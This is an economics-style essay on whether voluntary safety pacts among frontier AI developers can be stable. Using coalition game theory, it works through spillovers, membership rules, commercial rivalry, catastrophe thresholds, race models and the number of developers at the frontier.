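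Sharing findings without setting budgets jointly can slow progress. When half of all findings leak, each of the three firms' unit costs falls by 6.7 with no pact. If the firms shared everything but set their own budgets, it would fall by only 4.9, because each would leave more of the work to the others. If they also set their budgets jointly, it would fall by 16.4. Kamien, Muller and Zang likewise found that firms that share everything but coordinate nothing make less technical progress than firms without a pact. They also found that firms that both share and coordinate serve customers and shareholders best.

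Greenlee (2005), in *Endogenous Formation of Competitive Research Sharing Joint Ventures*, reached a similar conclusion about ventures that only share results. These ventures improve welfare when little would leak anyway, but banning them would be better when leakage is high. Developers who promise only to exchange safety findings should therefore expect some of their safety budgets to shrink.

### Who decides on new members

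When no findings leak, the two members of the pact in the example earn 773 each, and they would earn only 727 each if they let the third firm in. They would therefore refuse, even though admitting it would more than double the third firm's profit and raise the three firms' total profit from 1,881 to 2,182. They would admit it only if at least half of all findings leaked.

Poyago-Theotoky (1995), in *Equilibrium and Optimal Size of a Research Joint Venture in an Oligopoly*, found that the best research venture for society includes every firm, but the one that forms is normally smaller. Heumesser calls this smaller venture "entry-blocking" because it stops growing when another member would reduce existing members' profits.

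A pact can admit anyone who accepts its terms (open membership) or require newcomers to get the members' consent (exclusive membership). Yi (1998), in *Endogenous Formation of Joint Ventures with Efficiency Gains*, studied ventures that become more efficient as they grow. In Yi's model, an industry-wide venture is stable under open membership but typically not under exclusive membership, because members want to keep their rivals' costs high. Payments between firms do not remove that motive.

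The economist Francis Bloch had obtained the same result for open membership in a 1995 model, in which firms form associations to cut their costs before competing. Belleflamme (1998) showed in *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms* that the result holds only if the firms are identical. Suppose there are four firms, whose unit costs fall by 1, 3, 5 and 6 for each member of the association they belong to. In an association of all four, the first firm's cost falls by 4. If it leaves, its cost falls by only 1, so it is 3 worse off, while the other firms' costs rise by 3, 5 and 6, or 14 in total. In this model, a firm's own cost matters four times as much to it as a rival's does. The first firm therefore loses 12 from its own higher cost and gains 14 from its rivals' higher costs, so it leaves.

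This is different from free riding, because the firm gives up a benefit to weaken its competitors. A leading AI developer with an excellent safety team might reason the same way, since it has the least to learn from a common pool. If the second firm's figure were 2 instead of 3, that firm would want to leave the other two and join the first, and no grouping would be stable.

When spillovers are positive, exclusive membership becomes the better rule. In the benchmark with four developers, a member of a pact of three would gain by leaving to pair up with the outsider, but the outsider would lose. The outsider would therefore refuse under exclusive membership, and the pact of three survives. It cannot refuse under open membership, so the pact breaks up and total effort falls from 10 to 8. *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games* (Finus and Rundshagen,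 2009) compares six sets of rules and finds that agreements are easier to sustain when membership is exclusive and when forming a coalition requires more consent.

The same is true of research that leaks heavily. In *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers*, later published with Hyukseung Shin, Yi (1998) found that exclusive membership leads to more concentrated coalitions and more research. Heumesser reports Yi and Shin's simulations for up to nine firms, with 60%, 80% or 100% of findings leaking. With five or more firms, a coalition of all of them was never an equilibrium under either membership rule.

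In the three-firm example, all three firms join if everything leaks, because an outsider would get 727 by joining and 724 by staying out. With five firms and the same costs and demand, the stable pact still has only three members, as in the benchmark. Commercial competition between the firms does not change this limit here, because every firm benefits equally from every discovery.

### What developers might do together

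The activities that a safety pact could cover differ in how they affect outsiders.

| Activity | Effect on outsiders | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing alignment methods | Positive | Any developer can use them without having shared the cost |
| Keeping a private library of attacks and defences | Mostly negative | Members' models become harder to break, so customers prefer them |
| Sharing incident reports | Positive if public, uncertain if private | Everyone can learn from a public report, but a private one gives members an advantage |
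| Agreeing an evaluation standard that customers come to require | Mostly negative | A developer without the certificate loses sales |
| Delaying training or release | Positive | Outsiders get more time to prepare and may win customers from members who slow down |

A private library of working attacks is the closest match to the ventures that Yi thought would restrict their membership. If people trying to misuse AI find members' models hard to manipulate, they may also turn to outsiders' models. Members would have a good safety reason to exclude a developer, because the attacks are dangerous if they leak and every new member makes a leak more likely. But members would also have the same commercial reason as the firms in the example, and an excluded developer could not easily tell which reason led to the decision.

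Incident reports are harder to classify because outsiders get some of the benefit even when members share them privately. If a report leads members to fix a flaw in software that the whole industry uses, outsiders are safer too. An early warning of July's attack on Hugging Face would have helped anyone who relied on the platform. Public reports help outsiders more, but they also hurt the developer that writes them more, since it has to admit its failures to its customers. Developers would probably free-ride more by leaving details out of their reports than by refusing to join the pact.

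An evaluation standard combines a test, which can help developers outside the pact, with a certificate, which can hurt them. If its designers publish the test, it is a public good, because outsiders can run it on their own models for free. The certificate is valuable only to developers who have it. If any developer can earn one by passing the test, the standard mainly harms those whose models fail, which is partly its purpose. If only members can earn one, the standard also harms careful developers that the members dislike.

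Developers may not settle on a single standard. Belleflamme describes a study by Robert Axelrod and colleagues of nine computer companies that had to choose in 1988 between two alliances backing rival standards for the Unix operating system. Axelrod and colleagues assumed that each company wanted to join a large alliance, which was more likely to win, but also wanted to avoid its closest rivals. Using only these two motives, they estimated the actual alliances well. If the same motives apply to AI developers, the closest rivals, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, could back competing safety standards, with smaller developers divided between them.

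Rapid growth in membership would not show that a standard was good for safety, since developers might join only because staying out had begun to hurt them. Eyckmans and Finus point out that when spillovers are negative, a coalition of everyone does not always produce the greatest total benefit, even if it is stable.

### Safety work that also improves the product

Some safety work makes a model more capable or more useful. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began as alignment research. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from a model more than 100 times larger that lacked this training. Companies soon began using the method to help make chatbots worth paying for.

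For this kind of work, the cost-cutting models fit better than the benchmark. If members keep the method to themselves, outsiders have to compete with a better product, so the pact harms them and they will want to join. If members publish the method, outsiders get both the safety and the sales, and have little reason to join. Members make this choice after completing the research, so the same research can help or harm outsiders.

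Developers also have a commercial reason to do such work without a pact. They could easily promise it in one, but a pact that consisted mostly of such work would change little. The resulting AI systems would be more capable and might even increase the danger to the public. None of these models of competing firms includes that effect.

### Methods that outsiders do not adopt

Rivals may not adopt a published method if it needs a lot of computing power, slows the model down, or depends on know-how that the paper leaves out. Outsiders then benefit less than the table of activities indicates. Whether this makes a pact larger or smaller depends on why they don't adopt the method.

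Suppose an outsider wants to use the method but lacks the know-how, which it could get by joining the pact and working with the members' staff. If outsiders got 60% of the benefit from publications alone, a developer that left a benchmark pact of five would get 10.1, compared with 12.5 for staying, so all five would stay. Know-how that is hard to write down could therefore hold a research pact together even if no one deliberately withheld anything.

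Suppose one of the five developers values safety work only 60% as much as the others do, whether or not it joins, because it dislikes what the methods do to its product. If all five join and make the effort that is best for them jointly, this developer's payoff is about 3.2, but it would get 9.8 by leaving. It is the developer least likely to join and least likely to adopt what the members publish, so publication would do little to make its models safer.

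Even then, outsiders would gain something from the pact. If members' models cause fewer disasters, everyone those disasters would have harmed is better off, including developers that never read the research. Members do not get the same protection from an outsider that ignores their methods.

### Moats and cartels

The small-coalition limit applies to pacts to publish research or delay models, because their main benefits reach everyone. It would make sense for members of these pacts to control who joins, so that a member cannot easily leave for a smaller and less demanding pact. Private libraries and members-only certificates are more likely to attract too many applicants than too few. They need open membership, with published entry conditions preferably applied by non-members, although security may justify strict conditions for a library of attacks.

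A broad pact might include some activities that help outsiders and others that hurt them, so its overall effect on them would depend on the mix. If three developers delayed their models and also ran a members-only certificate, for example, the delay would help outsiders and the certificate would hurt them. An outsider might want the certificate enough to join and accept the delay, but the members might prefer to keep the certificate to themselves and let the outsider race.

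The distinction also separates two charges that critics of Amodei's plan tend to conflate. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's charge of "moat-digging" implies that the pact would harm newcomers, so they would likely ask to join it or sue to stop it. The plaintiffs in *Buist* accuse the companies of jointly holding back their products, as an output cartel does, which would normally help a competitor outside the group. Loud objections from Meta or a start-up would therefore be some evidence of a moat, but their silence would not rule out a cartel.

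## How commercial rivalry and catastrophic risk change the result

The benchmark leaves out two things that worry AI developers. Developers that hold back a model can lose customers to those that don't. They also fear a disaster above all other harms, but in the benchmark safety just improves a little with every unit of effort. Rivalry does not change the limit of three until it becomes strong. The threat of a shared disaster can remove the free-rider problem altogether, but only if developers know roughly what would trigger it.

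### Losing ground to rivals

To add rivalry to the benchmark, let *q* stand for restraint and charge each developer for holding back more than its competitors do:

payoff = *b·Q* − *c·q²/2* − *r*·(*q* − average *q* of the others)

Let *r* be the amount of business a developer loses for each unit by which its restraint exceeds that of the rest. If all developers hold back equally, no one loses business, so the best joint level of restraint is still *n·b/c*. The results in this section come from the model with *c* = 1.

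A developer acting alone now gains *b* from a unit of restraint and loses *r* in business, so it stops at *b* − *r*, or at zero if *r* is larger than *b*. Members of a pact lose business only to outsiders. In a pact of *m*, each member chooses

*q* = *m·b* − *r*·(*n* − *m*)/(*n* − 1)

or zero if that is negative.

As long as *r* is no greater than *b*, the limit of three survives intact. To see why, write *k* for *r*/(*n* − 1) and collect the terms. The payoff becomes (*b* + *k*)·*Q* − *q²/2* − *n·k·q*. Now measure restraint from a different zero point, using *x* = *q* + *n·k*, and let *X* be the sum of everyone's *x*. Apart from a constant, the payoff is

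(*b* + *k*)·*X* − *x²/2*

This is the benchmark with *b* + *k* in place of *b*. The size of the stable pact does not depend on *b*, so it is still three, and the pact achieves the same share of the possible gain.

The argument fails once *r* exceeds *b*, because outsiders would then choose negative restraint if they could. Since restraint can't go below zero, they show none and race. A small pact may also show no restraint, since its members would lose too much business to everyone else. The table shows the results for six developers and *b* = 1.

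| Rivalry (*r*) | Smallest pact that acts | Stable pact | Restraint per member | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 32% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.88 | 8.64 | 32% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 5.76 | 18% |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.28 | 14.08 | 31% |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 3.2 | 5.12 | 44.8 | 65% |

If *r* = 6 and one of the four members left, a unit of restraint would be worth a combined 3 to the remaining three but would cost the developer exercising it 3.6 in business lost to outsiders. The three would therefore stop restraining themselves, even without having threatened to, and the developer that left would have nothing to free ride on. At *r* = 9, members of a pact of four would restrain themselves so little (0.4 each) that a fifth developer would do better by joining. All six would sign only if *r* were above about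 21.6.

Strong rivalry therefore makes the stable pact larger, but it also means that developers would show no restraint without one. At *r* = 9, the one outsider gains almost nine times as much as each member, which members would struggle to justify to their shareholders. The pact is also difficult to start. At *r* = 6, the second and third developers to join would gain nothing, so four would have to commit together.

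Some evidence suggests that rivalry is relatively weak. Anthropic and Meta both showed restraint without a pact, Anthropic with its 14-day wait and Meta by delaying Muse, which this model allows only if *r* is below *b*. But either company might have expected to lose customers or face lawsuits if it hurried, in which case its delay would show little about what it would give up for everyone's safety.

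### When outsiders speed up

The analysis so far assumes that outsiders don't react to what members do. In practice they might speed up when members slow down, which climate economists call leakage. (When one country taxes carbon, some of its factories move to a country that doesn't.) Customers who leave a slower developer bring revenue to a faster one, which can spend it on computing power and staff. A developer that had given up on catching the leaders may also start trying again.

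Leakage makes restraint less useful to the members. If outsiders cancel two-thirds of each unit of restraint by the three members of a benchmark pact, a unit that was worth 3 to the members jointly is worth only 1. That is what a unit was worth to one developer acting alone, so the pact adds nothing.

A slowdown by the leading American labs could also slow Chinese labs. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that Chinese labs keep up partly by following American ones closely.

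Whether leakage is dangerous depends on which firm is speeding up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that share a risk of disaster, which depends only on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. In the cooperative equilibrium it describes, the leader pauses, the follower races until it draws level, and then both advance at the pace of safety research. The follower's racing adds no risk while it is behind. But the leader loses its lead by pausing, so it will pause only if safety research is not too far behind, and otherwise it keeps racing.

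*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the preprint that also contains the "Trust" and "Preemption" cases, describes a worse case called "Subversion". The leading state fears catastrophe enough to pause, but the laggard fears it less and uses the pause to overtake by cutting corners.

### A disaster that any developer can cause

Suppose a single careless developer can bring about a disaster that ruins them all. This is a weakest-link problem, since everyone's safety depends on the least careful. A developer will then choose to be careful if

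loss from the disaster × change in its probability > gain from racing

The change in probability is how much this developer's carelessness would add to the risk of catastrophe, given what the others are doing. Free riding is tempting when that change is tiny, but in a weakest-link problem it can be large.

In an example with six developers, each one that races carelessly has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. Every developer would lose 10 in a disaster, and a developer gains 2 by racing. If the other five are careful, racing adds 30 percentage points to the risk, so the racer's expected loss of 3 exceeds its gain of 2. No developer then benefits from free-riding on the others' care, and if all six expect each other to be careful, they need no pact to enforce it.

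But a developer gains less from caution when others are already reckless. If one rival is careless, a developer that also becomes careless adds only 21 points to the risk, for an average loss of 2.1, so it still narrowly prefers to be careful. If two rivals are careless, it adds 14.7 points, for an average loss of 1.47, and it would rather race. Two developers that don't believe in the danger are therefore enough to make the other four race too.

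Those four developers could all gain from a pact. Each one loses 2 by taking care, but its care is worth 1.47 to each of the four, or 5.88 in total. They again face a prisoner's dilemma, because any one of them would gain 0.53 by leaving while the other three carried on. The stable pact again has three members, since if one of those three left, the last two would abandon the pact.

This argument depends on a developer's own choice affecting the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which winner and loser suffer the same catastrophe, so it appears on both sides of each player's comparison and cancels out. Players then race however large the catastrophe would be, because the condition above multiplies the loss by a change in probability of zero. A developer that thinks a rival will build the same dangerous system a month later is in roughly this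 position.

### A known threshold

A disaster might instead happen only if the developers together do too little. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, studied this case by adding to the benchmark's payoffs a loss, *X*, that every country suffers if total effort falls short of a threshold.

With five benchmark developers and a threshold of 30, each has to make an effort of 6 to avoid the disaster. That is slightly more than the joint best of 5 without the threshold, and it lowers each payoff from 12.5 to 12, so avoiding the disaster is worthwhile if *X* is at least 0.5. A developer that dropped back from 6 to 1 would save 17.5 in costs and lose 5 in benefit, a net gain of 12.5, but the shortfall would bring on the disaster. If *X* is above 12.5, the disaster outweighs that gain, so each developer will voluntarily stay at 6 if the others do.

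For any threshold *T* above *n²*, the two conditions (in the benchmark's units) are:

- avoiding the disaster is best for everyone jointly if *X* ≥ (*T/n* − *n*)²/2
- each developer will do its share if the others do, provided *X* ≥ (*T/n* − 1)²/2

When the second condition holds, the developers face a coordination game. In one equilibrium everyone does its share, and in another everyone makes an effort of 1 and the disaster happens. A treaty only has to coordinate them on the better one. Barrett shows that such a treaty can include every country, however many there are.

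Under his treaty, a country that leaves can also end up doing more than it would have as a member, which is unusual. Suppose *X* is 18 in the five-developer example. If one developer left, the other four could cut their combined effort to 23 and leave the last 7 to the leaver, which would be barely willing to provide it to avoid the disaster. The leaver's payoff would be 5.5, compared with 12 inside the pact. This works only if the four can commit before the leaver chooses.

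The old problem remains between the two conditions. In Barrett's example of 20 countries and a threshold of 600, avoiding catastrophe is worthwhile once *X* reaches 50, but countries can rely on coordination only once *X* reaches 420.5. No treaty among them avoids catastrophe when *X* is between those values. With a threshold of 4,000, the gap runs from 16,200 to 19,800.5, and a treaty succeeds only in a range about 10 units wide within it.

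### An experiment with a catastrophe

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the idea on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Before choosing, the players proposed a group target and said how much they would contribute, but neither was binding.

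Each player's share was 15 chips. A player who gave none would save €6 and lose €0.75 in returns, a net gain of €5.25, but would trigger the €15 loss if the others had given exactly their shares.

Ten groups played by these rules. Another ten did not know how bad the catastrophe would be (anywhere from €10 to €20), ten did not know the threshold (anywhere from 100 to 200 chips), and ten knew neither.

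| What the group knew | Average contribution (chips) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 150.9 | 8 of 10 groups avoided catastrophe |
| Threshold only | 155.5 | 10 of 10 avoided it |
| Loss only | 77.2 | Catastrophe certain for 9 groups, 93% likely for the other |
| Neither | 79.9 | Catastrophe certain for 7 groups, 80–91% likely for the rest |

Both failures with a known threshold happened because one player gave far less than promised. When the threshold was unknown, a computerised wheel set it after everyone had contributed, and all 20 groups ended in catastrophe.

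The players who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than the others, about 166 chips on average. They pledged nearly 16 chips each but gave about eight. At least three-quarters of them gave less than they had pledged, compared with 2% of the players who knew the threshold.

### Why an uncertain threshold restores free riding

Cooperation collapses because each player gains by keeping chips back. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the group can be certain of safety only if each player gives all 20 chips. A player who keeps one back saves €1, loses €0.05 in returns and raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which costs that player €0.15 on average. The player comes out €0.80 ahead, but the chip would have been worth €0.20 to each of the ten players, or €2 to the group. This is an ordinary public good again, because the risk now rises gradually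 with each missing chip, without the sudden jump that had kept players contributing.

The same thing happens in the five-developer benchmark. Suppose the disaster would cause each developer a loss of 30. If they know that the threshold is 30, they can avoid the disaster without any enforcement. If they know only that the threshold lies between 26 and 34, with every value equally likely, the only equilibrium without a pact is for each to make an effort of 1, which makes disaster certain. A developer would do its full share of the safe total only if the loss were at least 46.4.

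Barrett's formula for each country's best choice suggests that a little uncertainty about the threshold does limited damage to coordination, but a larger amount is ruinous. In his example with 20 countries and a threshold of 600, the loss needed for full safety by coordination is 421 when the threshold is certain. By the formula, it rises to about 590 when the threshold could be 10 units higher or lower, and to 3,150 when it could be 50 units either way. His table gives 8,703 for the 10-unit case, which would make even slight uncertainty ruinous, but that figure seems too high given his own formula.

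A second experiment fits that reading. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, derived a dividing line and predicted that collective action would succeed when uncertainty was below it and fail when uncertainty was above it. Players' behaviour changed sharply around the line. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews the experiments, adds that an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold.

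AI developers are probably well above the line. Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months before a swarm of agents could take over the internet is a guess about timing, and nobody knows what level of capability would make it possible. Developers also disagree about how bad a loss of control would be, but by this reasoning that disagreement harms a pact less than not knowing where the danger begins. Research that narrowed down the dangerous level would help a pact even if it made no model safer.

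Developers can't get the same effect by agreeing on a capability limit of their own. In the experiment, the catastrophe itself was the penalty for falling short, but a developer that slightly exceeds an agreed limit may face no consequences unless the others respond.

### What models of AI races add

Economists and political scientists have also modelled AI races directly. The usual starting point is *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, several teams each trade safety for speed, the fastest wins, and everyone's risk depends on how careless the winner was. According to Roussel and colleagues' summary, knowing more about rivals' progress can make disaster more likely, because teams are then more tempted to skimp on safety.

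Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain in their model. The results differ because their two firms can change speed at any time, so each can respond when the other speeds up. Teams in the earlier model choose once, so learning that a race is close only makes them hurry.

Their firms care only about profit, which rises with a firm's own capability and falls with its rival's. What they do depends on how fast the risk of disaster accumulates once capability is ahead of safety. Take one of their sets of numbers, in which a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half of full racing speed. If the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead, there are three cases:

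- Below a risk of 0.5 per unit of time, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria, so expectations decide.
- Above 1, their pacing strategy is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

A risk of 0.5 means about a 39% chance of disaster in the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. If safety research moved at 90% of racing speed, the two boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Spending on safety research therefore makes it easier to agree on a slower pace.

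Stronger rivalry has a mixed effect here too. If a rival's progress lowered profit at a rate of 1.5 instead of 1, the lower boundary would drop to 0.25 and the upper one would stay at 1. Firms would gain more from a truce, because they would earn less if they all raced, but they could still get stuck in a race.

Roussel and colleagues let states regard the loss of control as worse than defeat. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe in their model and pausing reduces the risk as far as possible. On the simple condition given earlier, a state that expected racing to gain it half the value of winning would hold back only if it thought catastrophe more than 3.3 times as bad as winning was good. They find that racing is most tempting when the two sides are nearly level, and that a smaller prize for winning leaves more room for a pause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing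 to AGI*, doubt that the prize is as large as people assume, since a winner might not be able to dominate the losers completely. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work.)

The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) takes the more pessimistic view that the race remains a prisoner's dilemma as long as the players believe they can win and keep control. Overfishing visibly depletes the stock, which reduces the reward for cheating, but the reward for a lead in AI does not shrink in this way. The only way out the post identifies is evidence that racers tend to lose control of what they build.

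That evidence would have to concern danger to everyone. In the game used in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a careless company advances 1.5 steps a round instead of 1, but it runs a growing risk of losing everything it has earned. Its rivals lose nothing if that happens. Companies in the game are therefore careful only for their own sake, and none can free ride on another's caution. The game is close to Zuckerberg's picture of the industry, but it leaves out the disasters a pact would be meant to prevent.

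*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a bargain between unequal competitors in which the leader shares some of its older discoveries and the laggard stops its own research. If either breaks the deal, both race. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the bargain. When the stakes are high, the deal may work only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. In one example, it holds if the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard would rather race, and with a lead of three or more, the leader stops sharing.

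*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes disaster more likely. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

Two other papers are often cited alongside these. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, describes a race in which waiting to deploy a risky technology gives the racers time to learn more about it. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Trager (2024) study how much racers invest in safety when they are unsure of one another's capabilities.

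Even when all players want to avoid a disaster, they may disagree about terms. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* points out that agreements in coordination games generally enforce themselves, but players can still fail to reach one because each holds out for the version it prefers. A leading developer would like everyone to stop where they are, while a follower would like the leader to wait.

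Barrett's is the only one of these models in which some players can sign an agreement while others stay out. Fudenberg and Koh, Roussel and colleagues, and Stafford and Trager each model two players, so a pact must include both. In the race models with more players, each player acts alone. These models help explain when two leaders such as OpenAI and Anthropic might hold back together, but not whether they would keep holding back after Meta refused to join them.

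## Whether a handful of frontier developers is few enough

A limit of three members is bad news for a treaty among 195 countries, but an industry with only three leading companies could live with it. This is the most natural reason for optimism about safety pacts. The argument has three steps:

1. A stable pact has about three members.
2. There are only a few frontier developers.
3. A stable pact therefore covers most or all of them.

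The limit of three comes from the benchmark and still holds under moderate rivalry. The number of developers is a factual question but surprisingly hard to settle, and a strict pact could change that number.

### Why small groups do better

Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), argued that small groups can often provide themselves with a public good and large groups usually can't, because each member of a small group gets a bigger share of the benefit. Effort also falls with group size in the benchmark, where each of three developers without a pact makes a third of the effort that would be best for them jointly, and each of ten makes a tenth.

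In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), Thomas Schelling asked how many people have to hold back before they come out ahead even if nobody else joins them. In the benchmark, that number is two. Strong commercial rivalry raises it, to four in the example with six developers and *r* = 6. A pact needs at least that many members to be worth starting, but the number doesn't indicate whether they will stay.

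Developers also have to settle who joins. A pact of three among five is stable, but the two outsiders do much better than the members, so every developer would rather stay out. Ray and Vohra discuss a 1998 model by Avinash Dixit and Olson in which people decide independently whether to join, and the results are grossly inefficient in large groups.

The benchmark behaves in the same way. With five developers, joining changes a developer's payoff by 0.5 if exactly one other joins, 0 if two do, −1.5 if three do and −4 if all four do. These gains and losses balance when each developer joins with a probability of one-third. The developers then achieve 17% of the possible gain on average, compared with 45% under a pact of three agreed in advance. For *n* developers, the probability is 1/(*n* − 2) and the average share of the possible gain is 2/((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)), which is 100% with three developers,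 10% with six and 3% with ten.

### Counting the frontier

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier champions. Berkowitz's four leading labs plus Meta make five. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, groups together six leading Chinese AI companies, which would bring the total to eleven. Gul describes a rotating cast of dozens in China. An ambitious pact of three would achieve all of the possible gain if there were only three developers, 45% if there were five, 32% if there were six, and about a tenth if there were ten or eleven.

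Whether to count the Chinese companies depends partly on how far they trail. 80,000 Hours puts the lag at six and a half months, close to ChinaTalk's estimate. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks it could reach nine months. But China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3%, the smallest on record. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), which presents tests by Bloomberg Businessweek, reports that China has taken the lead on some indicators.

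These figures conflict less than they seem to. If the best scores rose by half a percent a month, a model six months behind would score about 3% lower. A small gap in scores can still matter a great deal if the capabilities needed to earn the last few points are the dangerous ones.

Developers behind the frontier already compete with the leaders for many customers. Businessweek had seven American and Chinese models build a website for a fictional coffee shop, and most of the sites worked fully. The job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. One San Francisco start-up cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. A task that most models can do is a poor test of the frontier, but it is fairly typical of what many customers buy. Developers that delayed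 their next model would therefore face more rivals than the three or five that might sign a pact.

The group of frontier developers also changes quickly. According to 80,000 Hours, all the most advanced AI companies were American in December 2024, and a month later DeepSeek released a model that rivalled their best. Even a pact signed by every frontier developer could be incomplete within weeks, so it would need a way to admit newcomers.

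### How a slowdown lets others in

The number of developers also depends on the pact. If only the leaders slow down, the followers will eventually catch up. The table assumes a lag of 6.5 months and gives everyone's speed relative to the pace before the pact.

| Leaders' speed | Followers' speed | Time until followers draw level |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Full | 6.5 months |
| Half | Full | 13 months |
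| Half | Three-quarters | 26 months |
| Half | Half | Never |

The followers' speed is the most uncertain part. ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who keeps up with much less effort by riding close behind the leader. The Chinese labs train on American models' outputs, copy efficiency gains that American labs have proved, and read about promising techniques. If the American labs held finished models back for six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead by less than one might expect, because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before.

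ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown is more compatible with an American lead than people think. That seems plausible for release delays, but less certain for a long limit on development, since followers with no leader to follow may put more into their own research. Followers in America would have the same opportunity to catch up.

If a pact of all five leading developers lasted long enough for five others to catch up, the share of the possible gain it achieves would fall from 100% among five developers to 35% among ten. The benchmark probably understates the damage, because in it every newcomer adds to the total safety effort, whereas a careless newcomer in reality adds a new source of danger.

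A pact can avoid this by being short or mild enough to end before the followers catch up. Amodei similarly wrote that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian thinks their policies imply the answer "the larger, the better". A developer that reasons this way will always find the pact too strict, however few developers sign it.

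### Governments, chip makers and cloud owners

The number of players would fall to two if the American and Chinese governments made the pact instead of the developers. In the benchmark, when there are only two players, a pact between them is stable and achieves the whole gain. But each government would have to control its own developers, and according to El Financiero, neither seems inclined to slow down.

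With six developers, three American and three Chinese, a separate pact on each side would together achieve 64% of the possible gain, twice as much as a single pact of three. Neither pact would lose members, because a developer would get a payoff of 13.5 whether it stayed or left, and 12 if it joined the other pact.

Osmani and Tol (2006), in *The Case of two Self-Enforcing International Agreements for Environmental Protection*, found something similar in Barrett's model of treaties. In their example of ten countries, a single treaty has five members, and allowing a second treaty brings in two more countries without shrinking the first. They found that two treaties work far better than one when there are few countries and pollution does a lot of damage. Like the earlier example of rival pacts, this comparison with AI leaves out any race between the two sides.

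Chip makers, or whoever else controls the supply of advanced chips, can limit how many developers reach the frontier. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power and argues that Chinese labs could not keep up without American help, including American chips. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon could also limit the number of frontier developers by refusing to rent out computing power for very large training runs.

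But chip makers and cloud owners make money from the race. A slowdown would directly reduce a chip maker's sales, while its competitors would share nearly all of the benefits. Google would be on both sides, as a developer and a cloud owner. It makes more sense to treat chips and clouds as tools a government could use to keep *n* small than to expect their owners to volunteer for a pact.

### If one departure leads to another

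The analysis so far has assumed that a developer thinking of leaving expects everyone else to stay. With five members, that is an odd expectation, because the remaining pact of four would not be stable. Someone else would soon leave, and the first leaver would end up as one of two outsiders to a pact of three.

Economists call a player farsighted if it considers where such a chain of departures would stop. *The Stability of International Environmental Coalitions with Farsighted Countries* (Mariotti and Ecchia, 1997) applied this idea to three countries and found that farsightedness made self-enforcing cooperation possible in several situations.

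The stable sizes can be found by working up from the smallest pact. In the table, there are ten developers, and a member who is indifferent between staying and leaving stays. Each member who leaves expects others to follow until the pact shrinks to the next smaller stable size.

| Size of the pact | Departures would stop at | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
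| 2 | No pact | 10 | 9.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 11.5 | 11.5 | Yes, barely |
| 4 | 3 | 14 | 15.5 | No |
| 5 | 3 | 17.5 | 15.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 5 | 22 | 29.5 | No |
| 7 | 5 | 27.5 | 29.5 | No |
| 8 | 5 | 34 | 29.5 | Yes |
| 9 | 8 | 41.5 | 65.5 | No |
| 10 | 8 | 50 | 65.5 | No |

If *k* is a size that holds, the next one is the smallest *m* above *k* for which

(*m* − 1)² ≥ 2*k*(*k* − 1)

The number of developers cancels out again, so the stable sizes are 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and so on, whatever the size of the industry. Rivalry does not change them as long as *r* is no greater than *b*.

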